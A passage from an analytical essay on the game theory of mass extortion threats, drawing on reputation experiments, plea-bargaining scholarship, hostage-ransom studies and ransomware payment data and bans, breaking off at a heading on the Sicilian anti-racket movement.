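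Defenders facing four entrants were about as likely to fight the early ones as defenders facing eight, although in theory they should have fought them less often. Fighting helped defenders, since entrants who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge. But defenders fought early entrants less often than the theory predicts, and later ones more often. Tingley and Walter suspect that some players cared about things other than money and that others never fully understood the game. If blackmailers are like these defenders, some will punish refusers even when the remaining audience is too small to make it worthwhile.

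The evidence that punishment deters later targets is weaker. Beck reviewed earlier experiments and found that many entrants kept coming in although incumbents fought them. Reputations worked better when players had a lot of practice, as in Jung and colleagues' experiment, where they played the whole game more than thirty times. Beck suggests that one response per entrant may be too weak a signal. In a new experiment, each incumbent met five entrants in a row. Some pairs could change their moves at any moment, and others only once a minute. Incumbents who could respond at once had a strong reputation from the first entrant onwards, while the others took about three entrants to build one. So a suspicion as small as one in a million, which is enough in the theory, may not frighten real people, but a blackmailer who punishes visibly and quickly can frighten them more.

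Real people also seem to behave differently when the same target faces the threat repeatedly, although this makes no difference in Kreps and Wilson's basic model. It does matter if Alice is also unsure whether Bob is unmovable, meaning that he would refuse even if certain of punishment. Both then have a reputation to protect, and the game becomes a drawn-out version of Chicken. Kreps and Wilson work out who has the advantage when the two can confront each other continually over small stakes. If those stakes are in the same proportions as Alice's and Bob's, and Bob thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Alice is cruel, he has the upper hand only if she thinks he is more than 68% likely to be unmovable. He needs such a strong reputation because a fight harms him much more than it harms her.

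In laboratory games, though, a reputation builder faces significantly more challenges from one long-term opponent than from a series of people who each play once, according to *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building*. The long-term opponent can use what a challenge reveals, while someone who plays once takes the risk and others get the benefit. This gives lone targets another reason to resist, and suggests that many one-time targets will challenge a blackmailer too rarely.

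### Would a blackmailer exempt known refusers?

If Alice were certain that Bob would never pay, she might save her $500 by leaving him out of the threat. Legal philosophers have argued about a similar question. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham held that it is useless to punish small children or the insane, because the threat of punishment could not have influenced them. H. L. A. Hart, in *Prolegomenon to the Principles of Punishment* (1959), called this argument "a spectacular non sequitur". It shows at most that the threat doesn't work on those people. Punishing them might still make everyone else more obedient, for instance by removing the hope of escaping punishment by faking madness.

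Hart wasn't recommending this, and thought it would sacrifice an important principle of fairness. Bentham had also seen part of the difficulty. He conceded in a footnote that childhood and drunkenness can't fully exempt people from punishment in practice, because it is hard to establish whether someone was in that condition. Alice doesn't care about fairness, so she only has to ask whether letting Bob off would lead other people to stop paying.

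One reader of *Blackmail, continued* thought that a committed refuser could announce the fact, and the blackmailer would pick an easier target. The reply was that unless the blackmailer can identify refusers for certain, he has to keep threatening them to stop other people from pretending to be refusers. Even a perfect test isn't enough if only the blackmailer knows about it, because people who would have paid may see a refuser go free, fail to understand why, and expect the same treatment. Kreps and Wilson found something similar in a version of their game where the chain doesn't know whether its rivals can be deterred. A weak chain often fights the first few who enter to keep the deterrable ones "honest".

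Pretending is risky, however, because the stakes are the same as for any other refusal. A selfish person will pose as a committed refuser only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. Even a fairly poor test can therefore discourage impostors, provided they know that Alice uses it. If she demanded $9,000, though, the test would have to catch 90% of them.

Another reader objected that this assumes a clever blackmailer. The reader said an ordinary American prosecutor might as well be running a short computer script: threaten many charges, accept a guilty plea if there is one, and otherwise seek the harshest punishment. Nothing a defendant announces would change what a script does. Someone answered that prosecutors follow the script because it works and brings them rewards, so they would eventually respond if it stopped working. The objector thought this would happen only if most defendants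 made their refusal credible, or if seeking the harshest punishment became noticeably burdensome. Milgrom and Roberts' model adds a further problem for people who refuse, because a blackmailer who does calculate can benefit when others think he might be following a script.

### When a selective threat pays better

A selective threat is one made only to people whom the blackmailer expects to give in. To compare it with a blanket threat, suppose Alice can recognise *K* committed refusers and leaves them alone. Some people who would have paid under the blanket threat may now refuse, either because they pose as committed refusers or because they no longer believe her. Let *x* be the number of these who get away with it and *y* the number she punishes. Let *T* be the cost of telling people apart. If we ignore the cost of making the threats, the selective threat earns more when

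*CK* > *Gx* + (*G* + *C*)*y* + *T*

The left-hand side is what the blackmailer saves by not punishing the committed refusers. On the right-hand side, she loses a payment for each person who gets away. For each person she punishes, she loses a payment and also has to carry out the punishment.

Suppose that 600 of Alice's 1,000 targets would pay under a blanket threat and the other 400 are committed refusers. The blanket threat earns her $400,000. If she can recognise all 400 refusers at no cost and nobody else changes their mind, leaving them out raises her profit to $600,000. If 100 of the payers also avoid the threat, her profit falls to $500,000. If 200 do, it falls to $400,000, the same as under the blanket threat. If more than 200 do, she would earn more by punishing everyone who refuses.

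If the test is free and perfectly enforced, the comparison depends on *C*/*G*, the cost of a punishment divided by the gain from a payment. A punishment costs Alice half as much as a payment brings in, so she breaks even if she loses one payer for every two refusers she exempts. If punishing cost her only $10, she would break even at one lost payer for every hundred exemptions, and she would have little reason to exempt anybody. If it cost her $5,000, she would break even at five lost payers for each exemption, although the selective threat would still have to earn something.

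Alice can lose less by letting Bob off if she does it secretly. If nobody learns that Bob refused, letting him off encourages no one else to refuse, and *x* and *y* are both zero. If everyone sees him go free and takes it as a sign of weakness, Alice may lose all her later payers, as the chain does in Kreps and Wilson's game after it shares a single market.

A selective threat can also succeed where a blanket one would fail. If 700 of the 1,000 are committed refusers and 300 would pay, punishing all the refusers would leave Alice $50,000 worse off, so she would make no blanket threat. If she can recognise the 700, she can threaten only the other 300 and collect $300,000. The refusers are then safe because she can recognise them, but their refusal no longer protects the people who would pay.

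## How a blackmailer who cannot punish everyone still wins

Alice threatens to punish everyone who refuses to pay, but she can't afford to punish all thousand of her targets. She has $10,000 and each punishment costs her $500, so she can punish only twenty. If all the targets refused and she picked twenty at random, each would have a one in fifty chance of losing $10,000. That is an average loss of $200, far less than the $1,000 she demands. On these figures, a blackmailer with so little money should get nothing from so large a group.

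American prosecutors, Armstrong's example of blackmailers who threaten a whole group, have the same problem. They get nearly all their convictions through plea bargains, although they could take only a small fraction of their cases to trial. In *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma* (2010), a short version of their 2009 journal article, the law professors Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar ask why defendants give in. They argue that reputation can't explain it, because a prosecutor can't become known for doing something that everyone knows she lacks the resources to do. If most defendants refused to plead guilty, she would have to drop most of the cases, and many of the people who now take plea bargains would not be prosecuted at all.

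Many of these defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor may have good reasons to punish them. But her bargaining power works in much the same way as Alice's.

### One bullet and a public list

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar compare the defendants to a battalion of unarmed soldiers facing one opponent with a single bullet, who orders them all to surrender. If they charged together, they would overpower him and lose at most one man. But he threatens to shoot whoever charges first, so each soldier waits for someone else to lead and nobody charges.

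*No Justice, No Pleas* (Crespo, 2022) quotes an older version from 1937, in which Henry Lummus, a Massachusetts judge, described a mob cornering a man with a revolver. Each member of the mob fears that he might be one of those shot. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's gunman is more effective because he tells the soldiers in advance whom he will shoot.

Suppose a prosecutor has ten defendants and the resources to try only one. A trial leads to a ten-year sentence, and she offers each defendant six years for a guilty plea. If all ten refuse and she picks one at random, each has a one in ten chance of serving ten years, or one year on average. To get any pleas from defendants who all refused or accepted together, she would have to offer less than a year.

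Now suppose she publishes a list showing whom she will try first, second and so on. The first defendant is certain to face trial if he refuses, so he compares ten years with six and pleads guilty. The prosecutor can still hold one trial, and the second defendant is now at the top of the list, so he pleads guilty for the same reason. This continues down to the tenth, so she never holds a trial, and the defendants serve sixty years in total instead of ten.

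Without the list, the ten are playing an assurance game like Bob and Carol's. If even one other person refuses, a refuser has at worst an even chance of trial, which means five years on average instead of the six for pleading guilty. Everyone refusing is therefore stable, and so is everyone pleading guilty. With the list, everyone refusing, the better outcome for the defendants, is no longer stable. The first defendant should now plead guilty whatever the others do, and once he has, the same is true of the second. Only the first faces a prisoner's dilemma at the start, but his plea leads the other nine to plead guilty in turn.

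Prosecutors don't have to publish a list. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that defendants often know the order already, because prosecutors give priority to serious crimes. Someone accused of murder knows he is at the top, and someone accused of manslaughter knows he comes before any thief.

A person who will never give in weakens a threat more when the blackmailer can't punish everyone. Suppose the fourth defendant will never plead guilty. The first three plead guilty, he refuses, and the prosecutor uses her only trial on him. The six below him on the list can then refuse safely. But if she knows beforehand that he will refuse, she can move him to the bottom of the list. The other nine then plead guilty, and she can still try him.

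### Why a pact unravels from the top

The obvious remedy is for the defendants to agree to refuse. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar imagine defence lawyers offering each client a no-plea form, which commits anyone who signs it to reject every bargain. The prosecutor must then either try the people who sign or drop their cases. If all ten sign, the prosecutor can try only one, and the other nine go free.

But the first defendant knows he will be the one who doesn't. He would get ten years if he signs and six if he pleads, so he doesn't sign. That leaves the second defendant at the top of the remaining group, and he doesn't sign either. The form fails even if it is binding, because nobody wants to be the highest-ranking person on it.

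The group would still gain from the pact, because the first defendant would serve four extra years while the other nine would avoid fifty-four years between them. If they could compensate him, he would sign. Crespo notes that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar concede in their full article that such side payments could defeat the prosecutor's strategy. Nobody can serve part of another person's sentence, but a movement can support a prisoner's family, and Crespo thinks organisers could provide this kind of help.

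It would also help if the defendants could commit themselves before they knew their places on the list. Each would then compare an average of one year with six, and all ten would sign. Crespo suggests organising people before their arrest, which might come close to this. A former prisoner, Eddie Ellis, reported in 1992 that 75% of New York State's prisoners came from seven neighbourhoods in New York City, so organisers would know where to start. But people may change their minds once they learn what charges they face.

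Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar give several other reasons why defendants can't coordinate. Most don't know one another, and a prosecutor can begin bargaining with suspects before she charges them. No court would enforce a contract that penalised someone for pleading guilty. Even small criminal gangs break down when prosecutors offer one member a good deal, and fear of retaliation can't fully prevent this because a plea can go unnoticed. Crespo disputes that pleas can go unnoticed, because defendants must enter them in open court, where other members of the pact can watch.

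### What an unclear order changes

The list has to be public, but real priorities are often vague. A defendant who might be first or fifth on the list should refuse the six-year offer if he thinks his chance of trial is below 60%. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that a prosecutor with more money can manage with a vaguer list.

To see how this works, suppose she announces only broad categories, such as robbers first and thieves second. If there are *g* people in the first category and she can afford *t* trials, each refuser's chance of trial is at least *t*/*g*, even if the entire category refuses. Everyone in it should therefore plead guilty when

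*t*/*g* > (years offered) / (years after trial)

Once they have, the people in the next category face the same calculation.

| Trials she can afford | Largest category that gives in, if a trial means 10 years | Largest category that gives in, if a trial means 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 person | 4 people |
| 2 | 3 people | 9 people |
| 4 | 6 people | All ten |
| 7 | All ten | All ten |

If she can hold only one trial and the sentence is ten years, she needs to put the ten people in an exact order. If she can hold four trials, she can divide them into five robbers and five thieves instead, and with seven trials she doesn't need an order.

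Harsher sentences have the same effect as more trials. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar reject the argument that legislatures must raise sentences to make up for prosecutors' small budgets, because a prosecutor with a clear list can already get harsh pleas. But when her list is vague, a longer sentence after trial gives her more power.

Alice can use the same method with her $10,000. Suppose she binds herself to spend it all on punishment if necessary, and announces that she will deal first with the first 199 people alphabetically. If they all refuse, she can ruin twenty of them. Each would lose $1,005 on average, slightly more than the $1,000 she demands, so anyone who cares only about money pays. She now has $209,000, which would pay for 418 punishments. The remaining 801 people face a better than even chance of ruin if they all refuse, so they pay too, and she collects a million dollars without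 punishing anyone.

### When defendants do refuse

Guilty pleas accounted for 97% of convictions in federal courts and 94% in state courts, according to a 2012 Supreme Court ruling quoted by Crespo. Crespo reports that trial rates between 1% and 5% are common. At a conference in 2019, the head prosecutor of one large city said his office filed about 7,000 felony cases a year and could manage four or five hundred trials. He also recalled hearing judges ask defendants whether anyone had used threats or promises to make them plead guilty, and said that defendants were expected to answer no even though "it was all about threats and promises".

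The sentence after trial can be much harsher than the one offered in a plea deal. *Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem* opens with three defendants who turned down an offer and lost at trial.

| Defendant | Year of offer | Years offered | Years after trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weldon Angelos | 2003 | 15 | 55 |
| Joseph Tigano | 2013 | 10 | 20 |
| Brian Whitton | 2020 | 5 | 15 |

These cases may not be typical, but if other defendants face similar gaps, prosecutors don't need a very precise list. On the years alone, someone in Whitton's position should refuse only if the chance of being tried and convicted is below one in three. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes*, a 1978 case described by Criminal Legal News, the prosecutor offered five years for forging a cheque and threatened to add charges carrying up to life in prison if the defendant refused. The Supreme Court allowed this.

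Defence lawyers have sometimes organised refusals to plead guilty. A New York public defender told Albert Alschuler, a law professor who interviewed lawyers about plea bargaining, that some prosecutors had begun treating forgery as worse than robbery. The prosecutors gave this up when forgery defendants stopped pleading guilty to felonies. In Los Angeles, public defenders once refused to enter guilty pleas for people accused of prostitution, and some private lawyers joined them. For two weeks most of these cases went to trial, and the courts eventually changed their sentencing policies. Both refusals involved a single offence, which may have helped, because people accused of the same crime can't be ranked by the seriousness of the charge.

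A Manhattan prosecutor told Alschuler that such a strike wouldn't last, because a few defendants would go to trial and their stiff sentences would soon make the defenders reconsider. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar add that lawyers owe loyalty to each client, so they can't sacrifice one for the rest. They also think that if public defenders became too good at organising strikes, the state could replace them with private lawyers scattered across many offices.

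In 2012 the law professor Michelle Alexander, writing in the New York Times, proposed a much larger strike, led by the defendants themselves. The idea came from Susan Burton, an organiser who had been in prison. Burton asked what would happen if thousands of people insisted on a trial: "Couldn't we bring the whole system to a halt just like that?" Alexander concluded that they could, but warned her that prosecutors would threaten strikers with severe sentences.

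Crespo argues that a strike would need surprisingly little support. If courts are already full when 5% of defendants go to trial, persuading another 5% to do so would roughly double the load. A county prosecutor also can't easily borrow staff from neighbouring counties. The prosecutor can even run out of trials before reaching the end of the priority list. Suppose a court can hold 30 trials for every 1,000 defendants, and 5% of them will refuse whatever happens. If these refusers are spread evenly through the list, the court will run out of trials after about 600 names, and the remaining 400 people can refuse safely.

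Crespo's main example is the prosecution of people who protested against Donald Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2017. Police in Washington arrested 230 of them, and the city's courts had held only 226 jury trials the year before. More than half the defendants signed an agreement to stand together in demanding trials. Twenty pleaded guilty, but prosecutors convicted none of the others and dropped most of the cases before trial.

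This shows that a plea strike can hold together, which Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar thought almost impossible. It is less clear how much the strike contributed to the result. A judge found that the prosecutors had withheld evidence that might have cleared defendants, so the cases may have been weak anyway. The protesters also shared a cause, as Crespo acknowledges, and ordinary defendants usually don't.

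Simple Justice's *Plea Bargaining 201* (2009), a blog post about Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's article, objects that academics leave out defence lawyers. A competent lawyer knows how few cases the court can try and should consider this when discussing an offer. The objection is good if the defendant would otherwise believe that everyone who refuses goes to trial. A lawyer could tell someone low on a vague list that the threat is probably empty. But an experienced lawyer also knows the prosecutor's priorities, and must tell a client at the top that the threat is real. Once that client pleads guilty, the next defendant moves to the top, and their lawyer has to give the same advice.

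Even a successful refusal might not leave defendants better off in the long run. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar don't claim that plea bargaining is clearly bad for defendants, because it is part of the reason prosecutors' budgets are small. They expect that without pleas, governments would spend more on prosecution or make trials cheaper rather than just let suspects go. *The Real Problem with Plea Bargaining* credits Professor Bellin with showing that people who want to abolish plea bargaining often ignore how much harsher the system would become. Crespo replies that defeating even a small strike would take enormous sums, which local governments might be unwilling to raise. Both views could be right, since a strike might win concessions this year and lead to a larger prosecution budget a few years later.

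### Dividing a group with unequal offers

A prosecutor can also create an order by offering different defendants different terms. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies this tactic in business deals where one party deals separately with many people and each person's decision affects the others. He examines what happens if that party can't steer them towards the outcome she prefers, or must offer them all the same terms. The answer depends on whether people become more or less eager to accept as others accept. Defendants become more eager, because each plea leaves fewer people to share the risk of trial.

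In such cases it helps to make the first person an offer so good that he will accept even if nobody else does. The next person then needs an offer good enough to accept if only the first person has, and so on. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan works out the best scheme of this kind for a large class of problems, including the order in which to approach people.

Suppose our prosecutor has no list and will pick one refuser at random. If all ten refuse, each has an expected sentence of one year, so she offers the first defendant slightly less than that. He accepts because refusing would mean at least one expected year, and more if anyone else pleaded guilty. At most nine people can now refuse, so the second defendant would expect at least 10/9 years from refusing and accepts anything below that.

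| Defendant | People who could still refuse | Offer must be just below |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1.0 year |
| Second | 9 | 1.1 years |
| Fifth | 6 | 1.7 years |
| Eighth | 3 | 3.3 years |
| Ninth | 2 | 5 years |
| Tenth | 1 | 10 years |

All ten defendants plead guilty and serve about 29 years between them. That is less than the sixty years the prosecutor gets with a public list, but nearly three times what they would serve if they all refused. The first defendant has no selfish reason to object, because he serves slightly less time than he would if everyone refused. The last few defendants serve most of the 29 years.

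If Alice's button worked only once, she could do the same to her thousand targets. She would ask the first for just under $10 and each later person for more, up to nearly $10,000 from the last. She would collect about $75,000 with a threat that would cost her $500 to carry out.

This tactic works only if people know what the others have been offered. The second defendant accepts 1.1 years only because he can see the first defendant's offer and knows the first will accept it. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that such offers can succeed when everyone can see them. They can't arise in equilibrium when offers are private and a person who gets an unexpected offer doesn't revise his beliefs about what the others received. Secrecy weakens this tactic, just as it weakens the priority list.

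### Divide and conquer in the laboratory

Another way to divide people is to rob one of them and share the proceeds with another. The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui tested this using Barry Weingast's model of a ruler facing two groups of citizens. In their version, one player is the leader and two are responders. When the leader takes from a responder, the victim loses 6 units and the leader gains 3, and the leader can give 1 of those to the other responder. The attempt fails only if both responders challenge it, and challenging costs them something whether or not it works.

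In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, Cason and Mui (2007) found that leaders were more likely to leave both responders alone when the responders could tell each other what they intended to do. Leaders did so only 7% of the time when responders couldn't communicate, and between 25% and 37% of the time when they could, depending on whether the responders sent their messages before or after the leader's decision. If everyone cared only about money, promises to resist would make no difference, because the favoured responder would never challenge the leader and so the victim wouldn't either. Some people evidently gave up money to help a stranger, which the calculations about prosecutors and defendants leave out.

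Leaders who could see the messages used them to decide whom to rob. Anyone who tries to organise resistance by announcing it therefore also helps the other side choose its targets.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, then had the same three people play together for many rounds. Leaders quickly learned not to rob both responders at once. The responders jointly resisted most early attempts, and after the first ten rounds more than 95% of the robberies had only one victim. Repeated play helped the responders somewhat, but without messages leaders still tried to divide them at least half the time.

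One reason was that leaders punished favoured players who sided with the victim. In a version with eight-round games, Cason and Mui looked at those in which the leader attempted a robbery in at least six rounds. The leader made the favoured player the next victim in 8 of the 9 cases where only that player had resisted in the first round, and in 10 of the 13 where the victim had resisted too. When Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels every round, so that leaders couldn't tell who had resisted, favoured players became significantly more likely to help. Private messages also substantially reduced the number of robberies.

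These experiments had only two responders, so each needed to persuade just one other person. A thousand targets would find it much harder to exchange private promises and believe them.

### Rule by fear

A blackmailer may not need the power to punish if the targets will punish each other. Suppose Alice can't punish anyone herself. She orders each of her thousand targets to pay $1,000 and to help punish anyone who disobeys, including anyone who won't help. Anyone who expects the others to obey also expects to lose $10,000 by refusing, so they obey too, even if all the targets hate her.

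The philosopher David Hume thought that a ruler couldn't start this way. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he notes that the few easily govern the many, even though "Force is always on the side of the governed". He argues that nobody would have reason to fear a tyrant whose authority rested only on fear, because "as a single man, his bodily force can reach but a small way". A sultan of Egypt could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to win over his soldiers. Hume concluded that fear can add to a ruler's power only once people accept his authority for some other reason. In *Rule by Fear* (1983), Gregory Kavka examined whether a tyrant could rule without such acceptance.

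Alice's orders show both the strength and the limit of Hume's argument. Her targets will obey if they expect one another to obey, even if nobody likes her or thinks she has a right to rule. But if they expect one another to disobey, they can all safely ignore her. She can't rule this out with a priority list, because the first person on it has nobody to fear.

A single loyal guard would be enough to change that, provided those who give in then carry out her orders. The first target surrenders to the guard, the second faces the guard and the first target, and the last faces a thousand people. Hume came close to this when he wrote that a tyrant's further power rests on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". A subject who wrongly thinks the others are loyal has as much reason to obey as one who is right. A ruler can therefore stay in power after losing every sincere supporter,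 as long as the subjects don't find out that the others aren't loyal either.

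## What happened when some refused and others paid

Kidnappers, computer criminals and the Sicilian Mafia threaten many people, some of whom pay while others refuse. These cases are messier than Alice's, because nobody sees the criminals' financial records and people who pay often hide it. They still offer some evidence on whether refusing made threats rarer and what harm came to the people who refused.

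### Does refusing ransoms prevent kidnappings?

The United States and Britain refuse to make concessions to terrorists who take hostages. France, Germany, Spain and some other European countries have paid ransoms. Governments that refuse argue that these payments finance terrorism and encourage more kidnapping.

For *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), the Washington research organisation New America built a database from public sources. It covers 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups had taken hostage abroad since 2001. Of these, 225 were from the United States, 148 from Italy, 143 from France and 137 from Britain. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken, and thought that instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen mattered more.

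Britain and France have similar populations and opposite policies on paying ransoms, yet nearly equal numbers of their citizens were kidnapped. Whether this is evidence against the idea that refusal deters kidnappers depends on how many people from each country the kidnappers could reach, which the totals don't show. If twice as many British as French reporters and aid workers were in Iraq, equal totals would mean that each Briton there was half as likely to be kidnapped.

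Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, looked at timing instead. They sorted countries into three groups by how often each made concessions, then used a statistical model to find when the rate of kidnapping changed. They estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimate is 26% to 57%. Timing has its own weakness as evidence, because a worsening war could lead to more ransoms and later to more kidnappings.

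The two findings may be compatible. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, kidnappers in conflict zones usually choose people who look Western and are easy to capture, and decide what to do with them later. If so, a ransom for a French hostage makes every Western-looking traveller more valuable, including British ones. Kidnappings would rise after concessions, as Brandt and colleagues found. But they would rise for everyone, so a comparison between countries would show little difference.

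The American and British governments had the same problem as Bob had with his neighbours. They were the only governments New America examined that strictly refused concessions, and their citizens made up 31% of the hostages in its database. A kidnapper who seized Westerners without checking their nationality could therefore expect more than two in three to come from other countries. Some of those countries' governments wouldn't have paid either, but the kidnapper could still profit if enough of them did.

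Refusal also does little to deter kidnappers who want something other than money. A group that wants publicity can get it by killing a hostage whose government will never pay.

### What happens to the hostages

The evidence about people already captured is much less encouraging for governments that refuse to pay. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Captors of all kinds murdered 90 of the Western hostages in the database, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons.

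The closest comparison comes from Syria, where the militant group ISIS held Americans and Europeans together. Chris Mellon, lead author of New America's study, told the podcast Civics 101 that they were "literally in the same prison". ISIS released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages in Syria. It murdered three of the four Americans it held there, and the fourth died in captivity.

The captors and the prison were the same, so neither can explain the difference. Hostility to the United States might explain part of it. New America accepts that the country's prominence contributed to its hostages' fate, but also blames the refusal to make concessions. Rescue attempts are another difference. Mellon told PBS that some countries that make concessions, such as Germany and Italy, lack the military capacity for a rescue. One in five attempts to rescue a hostage from jihadists ended in that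 hostage's death. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates held eight Americans. One died in a rescue attempt and another in an American drone strike.

France tried a policy between refusing and paying. After a failed raid in 2010 to free the aid worker Michel Germaneau, President Nicolas Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in the database came after that raid, including Germaneau's. But France still paid sometimes, including to ISIS in 2014, so kidnappers could still hope for French money while French hostages faced more danger.

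Whether refusing saves lives overall depends on how many kidnappings it prevents. Among cases with known outcomes, 28% of American hostages died at their captors' hands or remained captive, compared with 12% of all Western hostages. If the ransom policy explains the entire gap, refusing would have to prevent more than 57% of kidnappings to leave fewer people dead or captive. Undoing the increase that Brandt and colleagues estimate for 2001 to 2013 would prevent only 39% to 47%. If the policy explains half the gap, the threshold falls to 40%, which is within that range, so refusing could leave either more or fewer people dead or captive.

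This calculation is rough, and it leaves out whatever terrorists do with the ransom money. It also assumes that the refusing government benefits from the deterrence. If kidnappers can't or don't distinguish between Western nationalities, one government's refusal prevents very few kidnappings, and nearly all the harm from refusing falls on its own citizens.

### Fewer ransomware victims pay, but the attacks continue

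Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock or steal an organisation's data and hold it for ransom. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, tracks how many of its clients pay. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), published by Coveware's owner, Veeam, gives the following rates.

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
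| 2024 | 28% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| 2025 | 27% | 26% | 23% | 20% |
| 2026 | 23% | 19% | | |

The latest payment rate is the lowest on record. Only 15% of victims paid when attackers stole their data without locking it. Veeam cautions that the figures come from the company's own cases, which are not a representative sample.

Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, gets very different numbers. It estimates that the share of victims paying fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and then to 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The two sets of figures differ too much for earlier years for either to be a safe guide to the exact level, but both show the share falling.

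The number of ransomware attacks that criminals claimed to have carried out rose by 50% in 2025. The median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000, but total revenue hardly changed.

This makes sense if attackers care about the average return from each victim. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the average payment rose by 176% to about $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, even as the median halved to $150,000. The average rose mainly because a gang stole confidential records from prominent law firms and collected a few very large ransoms. The return per victim, calculated as the average payment multiplied by the share of clients who paid, rose from about $157,000 in the first quarter to $357,000 in the second. By this measure, attacking became more than twice as profitable even though the payment rate fell to a record low.

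Punishing a refusal also costs these criminals almost nothing, because they only have to publish the stolen files, whereas Alice must spend $500 to ruin Bob. Their break-even rate therefore depends mostly on the cost of the attack itself. If an attack cost $50,000 and the average payment were $1.88 million, fewer than 3% of victims would have to pay for the gang to break even. Some gangs keep their costs low and attack in volume. One of them, Akira, demands less than most but is paid more often than average, according to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025).

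Most victims who refuse probably do so for their own benefit rather than to protect anybody else. Many can restore locked data from backups, and those whose data was stolen have learned to distrust promises to delete it. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data after victims paid for its deletion. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market intelligence company. After somebody reportedly paid to have the records deleted, a second group turned out to have samples and made its own threats.

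Broken promises of this kind weaken the threat, because victims gain less by giving in if the harm may follow anyway. Criminals then have a collective problem too, because a gang can gain by keeping stolen data to sell or use again, but the distrust this creates costs every gang money.

### Can a small jurisdiction ban payments by itself?

Several American states, including North Carolina and Florida, have banned public bodies from paying ransomware attackers. North Carolina's ban covers the entire public sector, including courts, schools and the state university, according to StateScoop. Public employees there may not communicate with the attackers either. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*, Rob Main, the state's chief risk officer, says that the law takes the decision about paying "off the table" and that paying encourages more attacks.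 Florida's ban took effect on July 1, 2022. According to Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms*, it covers state agencies, counties and municipalities, which must also report attacks within 12 hours. It doesn't cover schools or universities.

An analyst interviewed by GCN (2023) thought it was "too early to tell" what these two bans had done. A year later, Coveware's *New Ransomware Reporting Requirements Kick in as Victims Increasingly Avoid Paying* said that attacks in Florida and other states with bans hadn't declined. Coveware opposes bans, and it published no state figures to support this impression. A proper test would compare attacks on public bodies in these states with attacks on similar bodies elsewhere, before and after the laws changed, but many attacks go unreported.

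Coveware's explanation is plausible, though. Attackers often don't check where a victim is before they attack. Even if they know the victim is in a state with a ban, they won't bother to find out whether it is a public body. They also expect desperate victims to find a way around the rules.

A small jurisdiction can't change a gang's overall profits much. Suppose a state accounts for 2% of a gang's victims, and a perfectly enforced law stops them all from paying. If 19% of victims everywhere had been paying, the gang's payment rate would fall to 18.6%, which is a smaller change than Coveware sees in a typical quarter. The law can protect the state only if the gang learns to avoid attacking victims there.

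A national ban on ransom payments might work better in a small market. Coveware thought Australia had the best chance of making one work, partly because criminals could give up on Australia without losing much of their market. Giving up on the United States would cost them far more. Australia considered a ban but chose stricter reporting rules and more spending on prevention and police work.

Ohio has a milder rule. Local authorities can still pay ransoms, but only with formal approval at a public meeting (*Ohio law to require local governments to formally approve ransomware payments*, 2025). This makes paying more embarrassing, but attackers also learn that the money may be available.

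Britain is planning the most ambitious of these bans. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), published on December 3, says the government will forbid ransom payments by the public sector and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The ban is not yet law, but the government intends to include it in its National Security Bill.

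The government has dropped a wider proposal that would have made other victims tell officials before paying, so that officials could block some payments. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours, but won't have to disclose a payment until after they make it.

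According to the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025), attacks will probably continue until criminals learn that organisations covered by the ban don't pay, and recovering from an attack may cost more until then. Criminals who want money should then lose interest. The Home Office put no monetary value on this benefit because it couldn't predict how criminals would behave.

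It estimated that the ban would cover about 12,500 public bodies and 26,700 infrastructure companies, roughly 1.5% of British organisations. Local authorities already couldn't use central government money to pay ransoms, so the ban would affect the companies most. The other 98.5% could still pay, although many are small firms and probably less attractive targets than a power company.

The Home Office also considered whether criminals would turn to organisations outside the ban. It thought the risk was low because ransomware attacks are opportunistic. But if criminals attack any organisation they can break into, the ban won't deter them from attacking hospitals. If they choose victims by willingness to pay, the ban may protect hospitals and send the criminals elsewhere. The Home Office accepts that this could happen but argues that the ban would still be worthwhile, because attacks on other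 businesses threaten national security less.

Criminals may also be unable to tell which infrastructure companies the ban covers. The government will tell those companies but won't publish a full list, for security reasons. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who don't know whether a victim is allowed to pay, and got no answer. A published list would deter criminals who want ransoms, but it would also show hostile states which companies matter most.

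### From Libero Grassi to Addiopizzo

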